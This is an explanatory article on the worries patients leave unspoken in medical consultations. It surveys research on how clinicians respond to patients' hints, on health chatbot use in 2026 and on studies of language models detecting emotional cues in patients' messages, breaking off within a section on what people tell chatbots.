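# Medical chatbots and patients' unstated worries

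## What patients leave unsaid and how it is studied

An unstated worry is a fear or concern about their health or care that a patient has not voiced in the conversation. Patients frequently bring such worries to doctors, who often never learn of them. Sociologists, linguists and physicians have studied these worries for several decades, mostly by recording consultations and less often by asking patients beforehand what is on their mind. The subject now also bears on health chatbots, which are text or voice systems that talk with people about their health. Most run on large language models, programs that learn to produce language from huge amounts of text.

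In an invented but ordinary visit, a woman of 44 tells her general practitioner (GP, the British family doctor) that she has had a headache on and off for three weeks. The doctor asks where it hurts, whether light bothers her, and whether she has vomited or noticed any weakness. She has not. He looks into her eyes with a light, takes her blood pressure, tells her it is a tension headache and suggests paracetamol. She thanks him and leaves after eight minutes. Her aunt died of a brain tumour, and she has thought of little else for a fortnight, but neither she nor the doctor has said the word "tumour".

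The doctor is very probably right. The Brain Tumour Charity (2026), in teaching material for GPs, puts the chance of a brain tumour at about 0.1% when a patient has a headache and nothing else. Referral guidelines call for urgent investigation when the chance is roughly 3%. He has made no medical mistake, but she still goes home frightened. When he looked into her eyes, he was partly checking for pressure inside the skull, which a tumour can cause. She does not know that, and he had no reason to think she would want to know.

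### Four kinds of silence

She may have kept back more than the tumour. Perhaps she also meant to ask about a repeat prescription and ran out of time. In that case she planned to raise a topic and didn't, and there may be no feeling behind the omission. Barnes and Woods (2024), in *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, reviewed 177 studies of recorded primary care and point to a structural cause. A visit for an acute complaint has room for one chief problem, but patients often arrive with several.

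Had she said "I don't normally bother anyone with a headache", or mentioned her aunt in passing, she would have given a hint, which is something a patient says or does that suggests an unpleasant feeling without making it clear. Researchers who code recordings call this a cue. A stated concern is a clear verbal expression of an unpleasant feeling, whether or not the patient gives the reason for it. "I'm really worried about this headache" is a stated concern, but the doctor who hears it still has to find out what she is worried about. In the visit described above she gave neither a hint nor a stated concern, so no listener could have picked up her fear of a tumour from her words alone.

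She might also have hidden a fact out of shame, such as that she drinks a bottle of wine most evenings. In that case she knows what she is hiding and may want it to stay hidden. Her unspoken fear of a tumour doesn't make the diagnosis of tension headache any less sound, but leaving out the drinking could make it wrong.

Finally, she may have wanted a brain scan but not liked to ask. An unspoken wish often comes from a fear, but not always. Her husband may have told her to get a scan, or she may dislike tablets and have hoped to leave without any. A doctor who infers a fear from a wish, or a wish from a visit, can easily be wrong. Over-inference means treating a patient as having a worry, wish or intention that their words don't support. It has a drawback of its own, as one of the best-known studies of unspoken matters shows.

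### Asking patients before they go in

Barry, Bradley and colleagues (2000), in *Patients' unvoiced agendas in general practice consultations*, compared what patients had in mind with what they said. They wrote to 645 GPs in the West Midlands and south east England, of whom 101 replied favourably, and picked 20 who varied in sex, location and size of practice. A psychologist and a sociologist interviewed patients before the consultation, at home if they had an appointment and at the surgery if they did not. The interviewers asked what the patients thought was wrong, what illness they feared, what they hoped the doctor would do, and whether there was anything they did not want the doctor to do. The researchers then taped the consultation, along with those of every other willing patient that day, so that the doctor could not tell who was in the study. They interviewed the doctor the next day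 and the patient again a week later.

The researchers analysed 35 of the 62 complete cases in detail. Every patient had come with more than one item, and most had five or more. Four of the 35 voiced everything they had come with.

Patients mostly voiced narrowly medical matters: symptoms and requests for a diagnosis or a prescription. Of the 33 patients who had symptoms to report, 24 reported all of them, eight reported some, and one man reported none. The items that most often stayed unspoken were worries about the possible diagnosis and the future, the patient's own ideas about the cause, side effects, not wanting a prescription, and the circumstances of the patient's life.

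One mother, whom the paper calls Victoria Morton, brought in her three-year-old daughter, who had had a cough for three weeks. Victoria had nine things on her mind but mentioned only three. She did not tell the doctor that she feared lasting damage, that a homoeopath had already treated the child, or that she would rather avoid antibiotics. The doctor found an ear infection, assumed that she had come for antibiotics, and prescribed amoxicillin. Afterwards he told the interviewers that he had realised from her body language that he had misread her, and that he need not have prescribed. Victoria took the prescription as a sign that the infection must be serious, which made her unspoken fear worse, and she gave her daughter the whole course.

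Tony Byron, a 42-year-old lorry driver with stomach trouble and a lot of stress, talked far more freely, which Barry and colleagues credit to his doctor's manner. He told the doctor that he expected to have a heart attack, but not that he disliked antidepressants, which had made him sluggish before. The doctor prescribed sleeping tablets, but Tony mistook them for antidepressants and never took the prescription to a pharmacy. He also did not go back as the doctor had asked, possibly because he felt awkward about it.

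Barry and colleagues focus on the antidepressants, but another line in Tony's first interview deserves as much attention: "My dad died four years ago of cancer of the stomach." Tony had come about his stomach, yet he did not repeat that line to the doctor. A patient can speak openly about one fear and keep back another that is arguably closer to his complaint. A listener who has just heard him talk frankly about heart attacks could reasonably think he has now said what worries him.

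Fourteen of the 35 consultations ended in what the researchers rated a problem outcome, such as a major misunderstanding, an unwanted prescription or a drug the patient did not take. In all 14, they traced at least one of the problems to something the patient had not voiced. The overlap alone is weak evidence that these omissions caused problems, because 31 of the 35 patients left something out, and a random draw of 14 would include none of the four who voiced everything about one time in nine. The finding therefore depends on the judgement of the two researchers who linked problems to particular omissions, and who knew both the interviews and the outcomes.

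The interviewers also showed patients a card listing things people commonly expect from a doctor, such as reassurance, tests and referral, which may well have suggested a few wishes to them. Barry and colleagues acknowledge that something can come to matter less to a patient during the visit, and they did not ask patients whether they minded leaving things out, so "unvoiced" in their sense does not always mean "suppressed". The main result would still hold if the true number of patients who say everything were three times as high, because they would still be a minority.

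At a feedback session, one GP said they got "so depressed" when they heard that a patient had about 18 expectations, because there was no way to address even three of them. Patients worried about wasting the doctor's time.

### Reading a consultation turn by turn

Interviews can reveal that Tony kept quiet about his father, but they are much less useful for showing when in the visit he could have spoken and what the doctor had just said. To study those details, researchers use conversation analysis. They examine recorded talk turn by turn, taking each speaker's response as evidence of how that speaker understood the previous turn. Sociologists developed the method in California in the 1960s, at first to study everyday talk.

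*Agenda Setting in Outpatient Consultation of Older Adults With Long‐COVID* includes a clinic exchange that shows how the method works. The doctor greets a patient with "Everything's good?" and she answers "I wish." His question invites a yes. Her answer tells him that something is wrong, but not what. The analyst then looks at his next turn. The doctor asks her why, which is evidence that he heard a complaint, and anyone can check it on the recording. If he had gone straight to her test results, the recording would have shown him passing over her remark. She replies only that she is not comfortable. He supposes that she means the pandemic and asks whether she caught the infection. She says that she did and that it was serious. She then asks for no help or advice, and the concern stays unmet.

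The recording cannot establish what the patient meant by "I wish". The doctor suggested the infection, and the patient agreed that she had been infected, but that doesn't quite confirm that this was what she had meant.

*Conversation Analysis*, a US National Institutes of Health training chapter for medical researchers, has an example that comes closer to worry. A British community nurse visits first-time parents and remarks on their baby, who is chewing something. The father agrees. The mother defends herself, as if the nurse had implied that the baby was hungry. Their replies show that they heard the same remark differently. The chapter suggests that the mother, who carries most of the responsibility for the child, may feel the nurse's visits as surveillance. That is plausible, but the recording doesn't establish it, and the chapter presents it as a tempting interpretation rather than a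 finding. Elsewhere, the chapter ranks meanings from public to private and places a patient's "No" that conceals an unstated anxiety at the private end.

*Making Conversation Analysis Accessible* (Tietbohl and White, 2022) describes how a researcher collects every instance of a practice in a set of recordings, examines each one in context, looks for a pattern across them, and then asks how the pattern affects the people involved. The field has grown large. The studies that Barnes and Woods reviewed come from 16 countries, with about two thirds from the United States and the United Kingdom, and most concern adults talking with physicians.

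A coding scheme works differently. Its designers decide in advance which behaviours to count, such as open questions, expressions of sympathy or hints of distress, and trained coders tick them off as they listen. The gain is scale, since coders can compare hundreds of visits and test whether one behaviour goes with another. The price, Tietbohl and White argue, is that the scheme lifts each remark out of the sequence in which it occurred. A coder using a simple tally would record one question from the doctor in the long COVID clinic and one negative answer. The lean of the question towards a yes would be gone. (The two methods do combine: once analysts have described a practice closely, they can count it.)

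A coder studying the visit of the woman with the headache would find no hint and no stated concern, and could not tell it apart from the visit of a woman with a headache and no fear. A conversation analyst could add that every question the doctor asked called for a short factual answer, and that he went from examination to advice without a pause in which she might have raised something. This would show that she lacked an opening, but not what she would have said if she had been given one. Only an interviewer might hear about the aunt, and only if the woman chose to tell a researcher what she did not tell her doctor.

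Barry and colleagues were able to check how much recordings miss. By the criteria of an earlier study, 15 of their 35 consultations would have counted as straightforward, but only three did once they took the interviews into account. A rate of hints per consultation, however carefully counted, therefore covers only the worries that showed, and counting the others requires another source of data.

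### Health chatbots in late 2026

People now ask chatbots about many of the same headaches. Most use a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and some companies have added features specifically for health. OpenAI announced a separate health space inside ChatGPT in January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and opened it to a limited group. More than 70% of those users' health conversations happened outside it, because health questions came up during other tasks, such as planning a meal. In July the company changed course. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version for US adults that can use medical records and Apple Health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. Microsoft has a rival, Copilot Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*.

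Consumer chatbots are easy to confuse with two similar kinds of product. Google places AI-written summaries above its search results, and many people read them without having looked for an AI. Companies also sell AI systems to hospitals, such as Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that hospital systems are used in a setting governed by licensing, malpractice law and device regulation, while consumer chatbots operate outside it.

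The largest usage figure is OpenAI's own count of more than 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health. It covers everything from lab results to building a healthier routine, so it doesn't show how many of those people were frightened. Surveys are more informative, though mostly American. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, ended in early March and found 32% for the past year. AP (2026) reported a poll from late 2025 in which about a quarter had done so within 30 days. The questions cover different periods, but the results are consistent. In surveys by the venture fund Rock Health, the share using chatbots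 for health information doubled from 16% in 2024 to 32% in December 2025.

Speed was the main attraction in the Pew survey, where 28% of all adults gave quick information as a reason, 25% wanted to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% mentioned low or no cost, and 15% wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor. Availability when clinics are closed probably matters too. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive, Chengpeng Mou, as saying that seven in ten health messages from US users arrive outside clinic hours.

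Discomfort with talking about a health topic is a less common reason for using chatbots, but it is the most relevant to unstated worries. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of adults, about half of those who use chatbots for health, use them to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. In the KFF poll, 36% of users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Surveys of people's reasons cannot show whether they then tell the chatbot what they would not tell a doctor.

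Many people do not follow up with a professional after asking a chatbot about their health. KFF found that 58% of those who had asked about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. These figures do not measure harm, since plenty of questions need no doctor, but they do mean that for a fair number of people, no health professional will have a chance to notice what the chatbot missed.

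Outside researchers rarely see chatbot conversations, even though these are already in writing and should be easier to study than consultations. Normally only the company that runs the model has access to them. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation and never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him. Even with full access, researchers would have the equivalent of only half of Barry and colleagues' evidence, the tape recordings, and would still have to ask users what they had been afraid of when they started typing.

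## How patients hint at a worry and how clinicians respond

The woman with the headache gave her doctor no hint of her worry, but many patients do give one, perhaps a stray remark about a relative or a question with more detail than it needs. Conversation analysts have described what these hints sound like, and researchers have used coding schemes to count how often clinicians follow them up.

### What a hint sounds like

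A 43-year-old American man went for his yearly health check with severe, persistent diarrhoea. A physician's assistant (PA), a clinician who works under a doctor's supervision, asked how often he drank. He said he usually had about three drinks, of a shot each, every day before bed. He added that this had only been going on for four or five years. The PA checked that he meant every day and said "Okay." The man then said, "My mom had a stroke five years ago." He explained that he helped his father look after her every night after work, then had a few drinks at home to unwind. The PA next asked whether he had noticed any blood in his stools.

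Beach and Mandelbaum's *My Mom Had a Stroke* follows the same visit through two more mentions of the mother's illness. About nine minutes later, the PA suggested that alcohol might have damaged the man's pancreas and caused the diarrhoea. The man objected that he had been drinking nightly only since his mother's stroke, while the diarrhoea went back about nineteen years. About three minutes after that, the PA asked whether he exercised, and he said "Not since my mom got sick." The PA recommended walking for half an hour, and the man said he didn't have half an hour. The PA then listed the benefits of exercise, including help with anxiety and stress, which was the closest he came to discussing the mother's illness.

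Beach and Mandelbaum explain this by how the man brought up the stroke, not by indifference on the PA's part. He mentioned it three times, twice to excuse a bad habit and once to dispute a diagnosis. A listener who is told bad news outright has to respond to it or seem rude, but when the news is part of an excuse, the listener can respond to the excuse instead. The man also put the stroke at the start of what he said and ended on going to bed, and the end of a turn is the part that most calls for an answer. The PA broke no rule of conversation, but he missed something that bore directly on whether the man could take his advice.

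The man hinted at a burden more than a fear, but patients can hint at a fear in their answers in the same way. In a 2001 study of a single American visit, Tanya Stivers and John Heritage called this answering "more than the question".

Typed text preserves this kind of extra detail word for word. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* (Shetty, Gregor and colleagues, 2026) quotes a patient who wrote to a Pennsylvania clinic about a blood thinner. The patient had skipped it for two days, then "got scared and started taking it again", and mentioned this fear halfway through explaining something else. Such detail may be harder to recognize as extra in a first message to a chatbot, though. The PA had asked for a number, so anything beyond a number stood out. A first message answers no question, so everything in it is volunteered, and extra detail can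 stand out in the same way only after the chatbot has asked something.

Patients also let a worry show by suggesting what might be wrong with them. In a 1998 study of 15 American patients, which Barnes and Woods include in their review, Virginia Gill found that patients offered their own explanations cautiously and in ways that left the doctor free to pass over them. The man with the diarrhoea did this when he disputed the diagnosis, making his case and at once backing away from it with "But I'll check it," "I don't know" and a short laugh. Gill, Halkowski and Roberts later analysed a visit in which a patient worked her way towards an HIV test without ever asking for one. A typed message can include "probably" and "I don't know", but it loses the laugh and the hurried delivery. If a patient types "it's probably nothing", they could be unconcerned or they could be asking for help, and the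 reader has only the rest of the message to go by.

If the woman with the headache had asked "Is it normal to get these at my age?", she would have been requesting a fact, and perhaps also trying to find out whether it was all right to be frightened. Her doctor could have told her, correctly, that headaches are very common, but she would still have been worried about a tumour. Text fully preserves this kind of hint, but the hint is nearly useless as a signal on its own because people who are merely curious phrase their searches the same way.

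Patients can also raise a fear by attributing it to somebody else. A patient who says "My husband thinks I should have it looked at" has raised the matter, but if the doctor dismisses it, the patient can treat it as the husband's worry. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) includes a chatbot example among 12 conversations between volunteers and older language models, which two experts rated. One volunteer, playing a 26-year-old new mother who was exhausted and breathless, typed that a friend thought she looked pale and irritable and might have postnatal depression. She asked what could be causing her symptoms. The chatbot listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar, but left out depression, the one condition she had named. The volunteer was working from a scenario and had no real fear to miss, and a real user might simply be passing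 on what a friend said, but the hint was there in the text she typed.

In *Concerns voiced by patients and GPs' responses during psychosocial visits*, Butalid, Verhaak and colleagues (2014) studied 512 Dutch visits, filmed between 1977 and 2008, that the GPs themselves had rated as entirely psychosocial. In the visits from 1995 onwards, 58.5% of hints and stated concerns came in the last phase, when the GP was giving information and advice, compared with 48.5% in the earlier visits. That phase can last several minutes, so most of these were not the best-known kind of hint, the one a patient gives on the way out. A long phase will also contain more hints simply because there is more time for them.

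Typed conversation loses the timing of a hint more completely than any other feature. A person can stop typing without a goodbye and come back three days later, so the worry they typed last may not end the conversation, and a chatbot cannot detect that they were about to leave when they typed it.

### Sorting hints and replies

Most recent studies count hints using the Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES), which an international group of communication researchers agreed on and published in *Coding patient emotional cues and concerns in medical consultations* (2011). The definitions of a hint and a stated concern given earlier are from VR-CoDES. When the group tested the system on 20 psychiatric consultations, coders agreed 81.5% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.70.

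Coders sort hints into seven types, lettered a to g. The line between a hint and a stated concern is thinner than the definitions make it sound. Zhou, Collinson and colleagues (2013), in *How Do Medical Students Respond to Emotional Cues and Concerns*, filmed 40 second-year students with actors who played a patient with irritable bowel syndrome. Their coders filed "I am very stressed at work" as a hint, because the words are vague, and "I'm quite frustrated by it" as a stated concern. Most of the disagreement between their two coders fell on this boundary. (Some researchers also object to the word "cue" itself, since it implies that the patient meant to signal something.)

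The coders then judge whether the clinician's next utterance gives the patient room to say more or closes the matter, and whether it refers explicitly to what the patient said. Butalid and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with replies to a patient who has a headache. "Hmm" gives room without mentioning the worry, and "Why are you worried?" gives room and mentions it. "Headaches are very common" closes the matter without mentioning the worry. "You do not need to worry, headaches are very common" mentions the worry but still closes the matter, even if it is kind and accurate.

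Tone matters a good deal when coders judge whether a clinician's reply invites a patient to say more or closes the subject. Otte, Roodbeen and colleagues (2022), in *Affective communication with patients with limited health literacy in the palliative phase*, filmed 18 Dutch patients with lung cancer or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). One patient said that first hearing the news had been hellish, and the clinician answered "Right. Right?", which the coder took as an invitation to continue. Another said "I don't want to suffer", and the coder took the same words in reply, transcribed as "Right, right", as closing the subject.

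The table lists the seven types and the share of each that neurologists and students closed down. The figures for neurologists come from Del Piccolo, Pietrolongo and colleagues (2015), *Patient Expression of Emotions and Neurologist Responses in First Multiple Sclerosis Consultations*, and those for students come from Zhou and colleagues. The examples quote the students' simulated patients, except for type d, which quotes a real patient with multiple sclerosis (MS), and type g, which is invented. The last column is based on the definitions, not on a test.

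| Type | Example | Neurologists closed | Students closed | In typed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. Vague words for a feeling | "I'm bit fed up with it" | 18 of 36 (50%) | 13 of 62 (21%) | Survives |
| b. Emphasis, metaphor, uncertainty, hope | "there must be something they can do" | 105 of 204 (51%) | 60 of 140 (43%) | Survives |
| c. Trouble with sleep, energy or concentration | "you just can't concentrate on anything" | 15 of 31 (48%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | Survives, but reads as a symptom |
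| d. A stressful circumstance, mentioned neutrally | "it's getting too stressful to go to Milan" | 90 of 129 (70%) | 22 of 62 (35%) | Words survive; the pause or stress that marks them out does not |
| e. Repeating an earlier remark | "something really needs to be investigated", said again | 2 of 6 | 2 of 8 | Survives |
| f. Sighs, tears, silence | A big sigh, then silence | 24 of 36 (67%) | 2 of 5 | Lost |
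| g. A feeling from the past | "I was terrified last winter" | 30 of 50 (60%) | None occurred | Survives |
| Stated concern | "I am worried about this episode" | 34 of 45 (76%) | 21 of 59 (36%) | Survives |

### How often clinicians close a hint down

Del Piccolo and colleagues recorded 88 first consultations with ten neurologists at four Italian MS centres. Patients gave 492 hints and stated 45 concerns, or between five and six hints per visit and about one stated concern every two visits. The neurologists closed off discussion of 58% of the hints and 76% of the stated concerns, usually by changing the subject, ignoring them or giving medical advice.

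In one exchange, a patient said that cortisone made her nervous and that she was always anxious when taking it. The neurologist proposed a further 1.5 grams for three days. Another patient asked why this had to happen to her and said it was horrible, and the neurologist answered that "it's not the end of the world". He added, presumably to comfort her, that many of his patients led normal lives.

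In the Italian study, the neurologists closed down a plainly stated feeling more often than a veiled one, so speaking plainly may not help patients get their worries discussed. Del Piccolo and colleagues note that researchers saw the same pattern in a hospital study across several specialties. One possible reason is that a doctor has to ask what a vague remark means, whereas "I'm anxious" sounds complete and invites a remedy. The pattern is not universal, since the students closed down 38% of hints and 36% of stated concerns.

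Patients who scored above the threshold on an anxiety questionnaire before the visit gave more hints, and the odds that the neurologist would close down any one hint were about twice as high as for other patients (odds ratio 2.17, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 3.57). The researchers did not adjust that figure for other differences between patients. Doctors may lose patience as anxious remarks accumulate, which fits the students' results: they were more likely to close down a hint late in the consultation and when the patient had been talking for longer.

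The students also closed down 13 of the 18 hints about tiredness or poor concentration, a far higher share than for any other common type of hint. A medical student who hears that a patient is very tired has a list of reasonable follow-up questions ready, but the list doesn't include how the patient feels about being tired.

Otte and colleagues found that clinicians gave patients more room. They counted 101 hints and 11 stated concerns in 18 visits, and 58% of the replies allowed the patient to say more. But only 8% took up the emotion rather than the content. When a patient with COPD said "I think I'm suffocating", the clinician explained that the disease does not kill people by suffocation. That may have reassured a patient who was afraid of suffocating to death, but the clinician did not find out whether this was the patient's fear.

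The Dutch GPs closed down patients' hints and concerns least often. Patients averaged 8.64 hints and 0.80 stated concerns per visit, and 92% of visits contained at least one hint or concern. Butalid and colleagues estimated reply rates separately for visits with psychological, social and physical symptoms, and closing replies made up between about an eighth and a quarter of the total. The sample favoured a low rate, since the study included only visits that the GPs themselves had called psychosocial. The GPs also gave patients only minimal encouragement to say more, and their most common replies by far were silence and "hmm".

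Part of the gap between the GPs and the neurologists may come from how silences were coded. Butalid and colleagues had video of the GPs, while Del Piccolo and colleagues had only sound and transcripts of the neurologists. *The use of supportive communication when responding to older people's emotional distress*, a study of home-care nursing staff, also relied on sound. Its coders could not use the code for an inviting silence, so by default they coded silences as ignoring the patient. Even so, ignoring or blocking made up only 131 of 638 replies. If Del Piccolo and colleagues' coders followed the same rule, some of the neurologists' 58% could be pauses in which the doctor looked up and waited, which would have been visible only on video.

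"Closed down" also doesn't necessarily mean "missed for good", because these studies mostly code the clinician's next utterance. A neurologist who responds to a patient's remark with advice and returns to the remark five minutes later is still coded as having closed it down. The PA in the American visit had three chances over more than ten minutes and took none, but coding only the next utterance would not distinguish him from a colleague who returned to the stroke at the end.

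### Whether a missed hint does harm

There is little direct evidence on whether patients fare worse when clinicians close down their hints, and none of the teams just described followed patients afterwards to find out. Otte and colleagues cite earlier studies to support their statement that patients remember more information and are more satisfied when replies address their emotions. Remembering what the doctor said is useful, but it isn't the same as better health. Zhou and colleagues found that examiners gave higher marks to students who closed down fewer hints, but this is mainly evidence of what examiners prefer.

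Barry and colleagues' interviews come closer to showing the effects of a missed hint, since they linked misunderstandings and unwanted prescriptions to what patients had left out. But the patients never voiced these matters, so the doctors had no hint to miss. Anxiety would also confound a simple comparison between patients whose hints were taken up and patients whose hints were closed down. Anxious patients hint more and get closed down more, so if they later slept badly or skipped their tablets, their anxiety could account for all of it.

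The recordings show some consequences of missing a hint. The PA recommended half an hour of walking to a man who had just explained why he had no time. The patient who became anxious on cortisone was describing a side effect as well as a feeling, and the neurologist addressed neither. In cases like these, the hint contained information the clinician needed to make a good plan. It seems that missing hints can spoil a plan and probably leaves some people more frightened than they need be, but nobody seems to have measured how often it makes them ill.

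### Hints in writing

The counts suggest that most hints are in patients' words, so a chatbot could still receive them in typed messages. Sighs, tears and silences made up 36 of the 492 hints to the Italian neurologists, about 7%, and five of the 295 to the students. The true share is higher, because a sound recording cannot pick up a frown or a glance away. Typing could also hide neutral mentions of something stressful (type d), which coders often recognise by a pause or a change of voice. These made up another 26% of the hints in the MS clinics, so typing might remove or obscure as much as a third of the hints.

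People may also be blunter when they write. Grimsbø, Ruland and Finset (2012), in *Cancer patients' expressions of emotional cues and concerns and oncology nurses' responses*, applied the Verona codes to 283 messages that 60 patients with breast or prostate cancer sent to a nurse service. They found 102 hints and 33 stated concerns. Stated concerns were about 24% of the total, compared with 8% in the MS clinics and 10% among Otte and colleagues' lung patients. The comparison is only suggestive, because the patients had different illnesses and these ones were writing to a service that existed to hear from them. The nurses responded to 85.2% of what patients expressed, and to more than half of it with a mixture of information and empathy. According to a later article from Oslo Metropolitan University discussing the results, one reason may be that nurses answering in writing have more time to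 notice a concern and think about it.

Results from ordinary clinic messages are less encouraging. Shetty and colleagues read 1,100 messages that patients had sent to family doctors through an online portal and found an opening for empathy, a broader category than the Verona hint, in 576. Nearly all of these (539) described a problem or hardship, but only 86 stated a negative emotion. Clinicians expressed empathy in 64 of their 483 replies, or about 13%. The standard was fairly strict, since an attentive reply counted only if the clinician also confirmed that the patient's difficulty was legitimate or shared the feeling. Some patients who got no written reply may have received a phone call.

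In place of tone of voice, patients wrote whole sentences in capitals, added exclamation marks and typed "ugh", all of which the coders treated as anger or frustration. The coders had also planned to record how strong each feeling was, but gave up because they could not judge it from the text alone. That is a serious loss, because a GP can often hear whether "I'm a bit worried" is a pleasantry or the reason for the visit.

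One advantage of written hints is that a careful reader can go back to them. The remark about the aunt is still on the screen ten messages later. Repetition, which was rare among both the neurologists' and the students' patients, should be easy for software to find.

### Language models looking for hints

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a language model against the Verona codes. The closest is *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (Randhawa, Raza and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,296 questions that patients had typed to online doctors. Two people without medical training, both from Pakistan, labelled every question, and so did GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The labels recorded whether an emotional reaction from the doctor would be appropriate and whether the doctor should show an understanding of what the patient was feeling or going through.

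GPT-4o matched the human labels on 81% of queries for emotional reaction and 83% for understanding, but the researchers calculated these figures only on the 820 queries where the two human labelers agreed on both points. This excluded the more than a third of queries on which the labelers had disagreed, so the scores cover only the clear cases. Across the full set, the two labelers agreed on 76% of queries for emotional reaction and 69% for understanding.

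The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier that looks only at which words and short phrases occur in a query. It scored 84% and 80% on a sample of the agreed queries, while a small neural network scored 92% and 87%. Since words and short phrases alone allow scores this high, most of the agreed queries probably contain openly emotional words, in which worried people more or less say that they are worried.

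Implied distress was the hardest thing to label. One of the researchers reviewed 50 queries from the two categories that cover it and judged that more than half could reasonably be labeled either way. In one query, a woman asked about pain and her menstrual cycle. The female annotator saw distressing uncertainty, and the male annotator saw a factual question. Neither reading was obviously wrong, and the annotators could not ask the woman what she meant.

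When GPT-4o disagreed with the human annotators, it often labelled queries as more emotional than they did. It marked 100 queries as serious enough to deserve an emotional reaction when neither annotator had. In a sample of 25 of these, the researchers agreed with the model on 40%, such as a query about complications after a liver transplant whose seriousness the annotators had missed. In 44%, the model had overreacted to a vivid but minor complaint, such as a numb lip after dental trouble. When the model labelled patients as troubled by their symptoms or circumstances and the annotators disagreed, it had confused physical discomfort with distress about three-quarters of the time. Randhawa and colleagues suspect that mostly Western training text is part of the cause, though with only two annotators it is difficult to separate culture from temperament.

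Other results are less solid. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a classifier, built on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, that sorts sentences from patients' messages by the kind of opening for empathy they contain. One of its three guesses per sentence was right 85.3% of the time, but the 202 sentences came from just ten messages. *SocialLM* (2025) concludes that language models can act as "text-based sensors" of how patients and clinicians relate to each other, which is a broader subject than hints at a worry.

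GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would very likely do better on the clear cases, but even a better model can't detect what nobody said. *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (Chen, Mau and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts of 245 American ear, nose and throat visits with questionnaires that the patients had usually filled in shortly beforehand. The questionnaires asked about voice, cough and swallowing, with ten items each. GPT-5 read each transcript and tried to infer the patient's answer to each item, with instructions to abstain if it found no direct evidence. It abstained on 63% of items. One of the researchers checked 120 of its decisions against the transcripts and upheld every one, so the model was not simply overlooking evidence.

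The items patients didn't bring up were often the ones closest to a worry. Patients talked about being hard to hear, less often about feeling excluded from conversation, and seldom about being embarrassed by a cough. When GPT-5 did find evidence of a problem, it tended to rate it as milder than the patient had, by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some patients may not have mentioned a problem such as embarrassment because they had just reported it on a form and saw no need to repeat it, particularly if the doctor had the form.

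The two models erred in opposite directions, and their instructions may partly explain why. Randhawa and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of emotional categories to look for, and it found too many. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5 to hold back unless it had direct evidence, and it found too few. Designers of health chatbots have to choose a point between these two approaches, and that choice can matter as much as which model they use.

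### The same hint with two replies

Suppose the woman with the headache goes home and types, "Had a headache on and off for 3 weeks, which isn't like me. My aunt was only 46. Is that normal?" Her message contains at least two hints. The remark about her aunt is neutral, but it stands out in a question about headaches, and she doesn't say what happened to her aunt. She might also be asking for more than a fact when she writes "Is that normal?"

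A chatbot could reply: "Headaches that come and go for a few weeks are common, and most are tension headaches. Rest, fluids and paracetamol often help. See a doctor promptly if the pain suddenly gets worse, or if you notice weakness, vomiting or changes in your vision." The advice is sound, but under the Verona codes it is information that closes off discussion, and adding "Sorry to hear that" would not change the coding much. Amelung and colleagues found roughly this pattern in chatbots, which said they were sorry about the first complaint and then raised alarming possibilities with no further sign of concern.

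The Dutch GPs would have said "hmm" and waited, but a chatbot can't do that. In one of Amelung and colleagues' conversations, the model returned an empty message. One of the two raters saw this failure to respond as a technical fault, and the other saw it as hostility. A chatbot has to use words to give the patient room to say more, so it must be more explicit than a doctor who merely looks up from the desk.

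It might write: "Three weeks is a long time to put up with a headache. Have you had any vomiting, weakness or changes in your sight? You also mentioned your aunt. What happened to her?" The reply keeps the medical question because her answer could matter more than anything else in the conversation. The question about her aunt comes last, where it is hardest to skip. The reply also doesn't mention a tumour, leaving her to raise it. She may write back that her aunt had a brain tumour, or that her aunt had terrible migraines at that age and grew out of them.

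## What people tell a chatbot and what they hold back

A chatbot can ask about the aunt only if the woman with the headache mentions her, as she does in the invented message above. Real users may leave out such a remark because they doubt that a machine can use it, or because they want to keep it private. They may also tell a machine things they would never tell a doctor.

### Shorter reports for a machine

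Moritz Reis, a psychologist at the University of Würzburg, and his colleagues asked 500 people to write reports of two common complaints, an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms. They told participants that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. Reports for a doctor averaged 255.6 characters. Those for a chatbot averaged 228.7 and were less suitable for judging how urgently the writer needed care (*Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete*, University of Würzburg, 2026). The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

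The difference is about 27 characters, or roughly a tenth, which is enough for a short sentence like "My aunt was only 46." The published figures don't show what people left out, and it could have been a second adjective for the pain. Still, someone who reports only what they think a machine can use might well leave out a relative's illness before they leave out the location of the headache.

Reis and colleagues suspect that the main cause is "uniqueness neglect", the assumption that a machine matches people to standard patterns and can't account for what is particular to their case. They also mention privacy and doubts about a chatbot's skill at diagnosis. These reasons are plausible, but they aren't findings. If the first is right, patients may well keep their worries from a chatbot, since a worry usually depends on particulars such as one aunt and her age.

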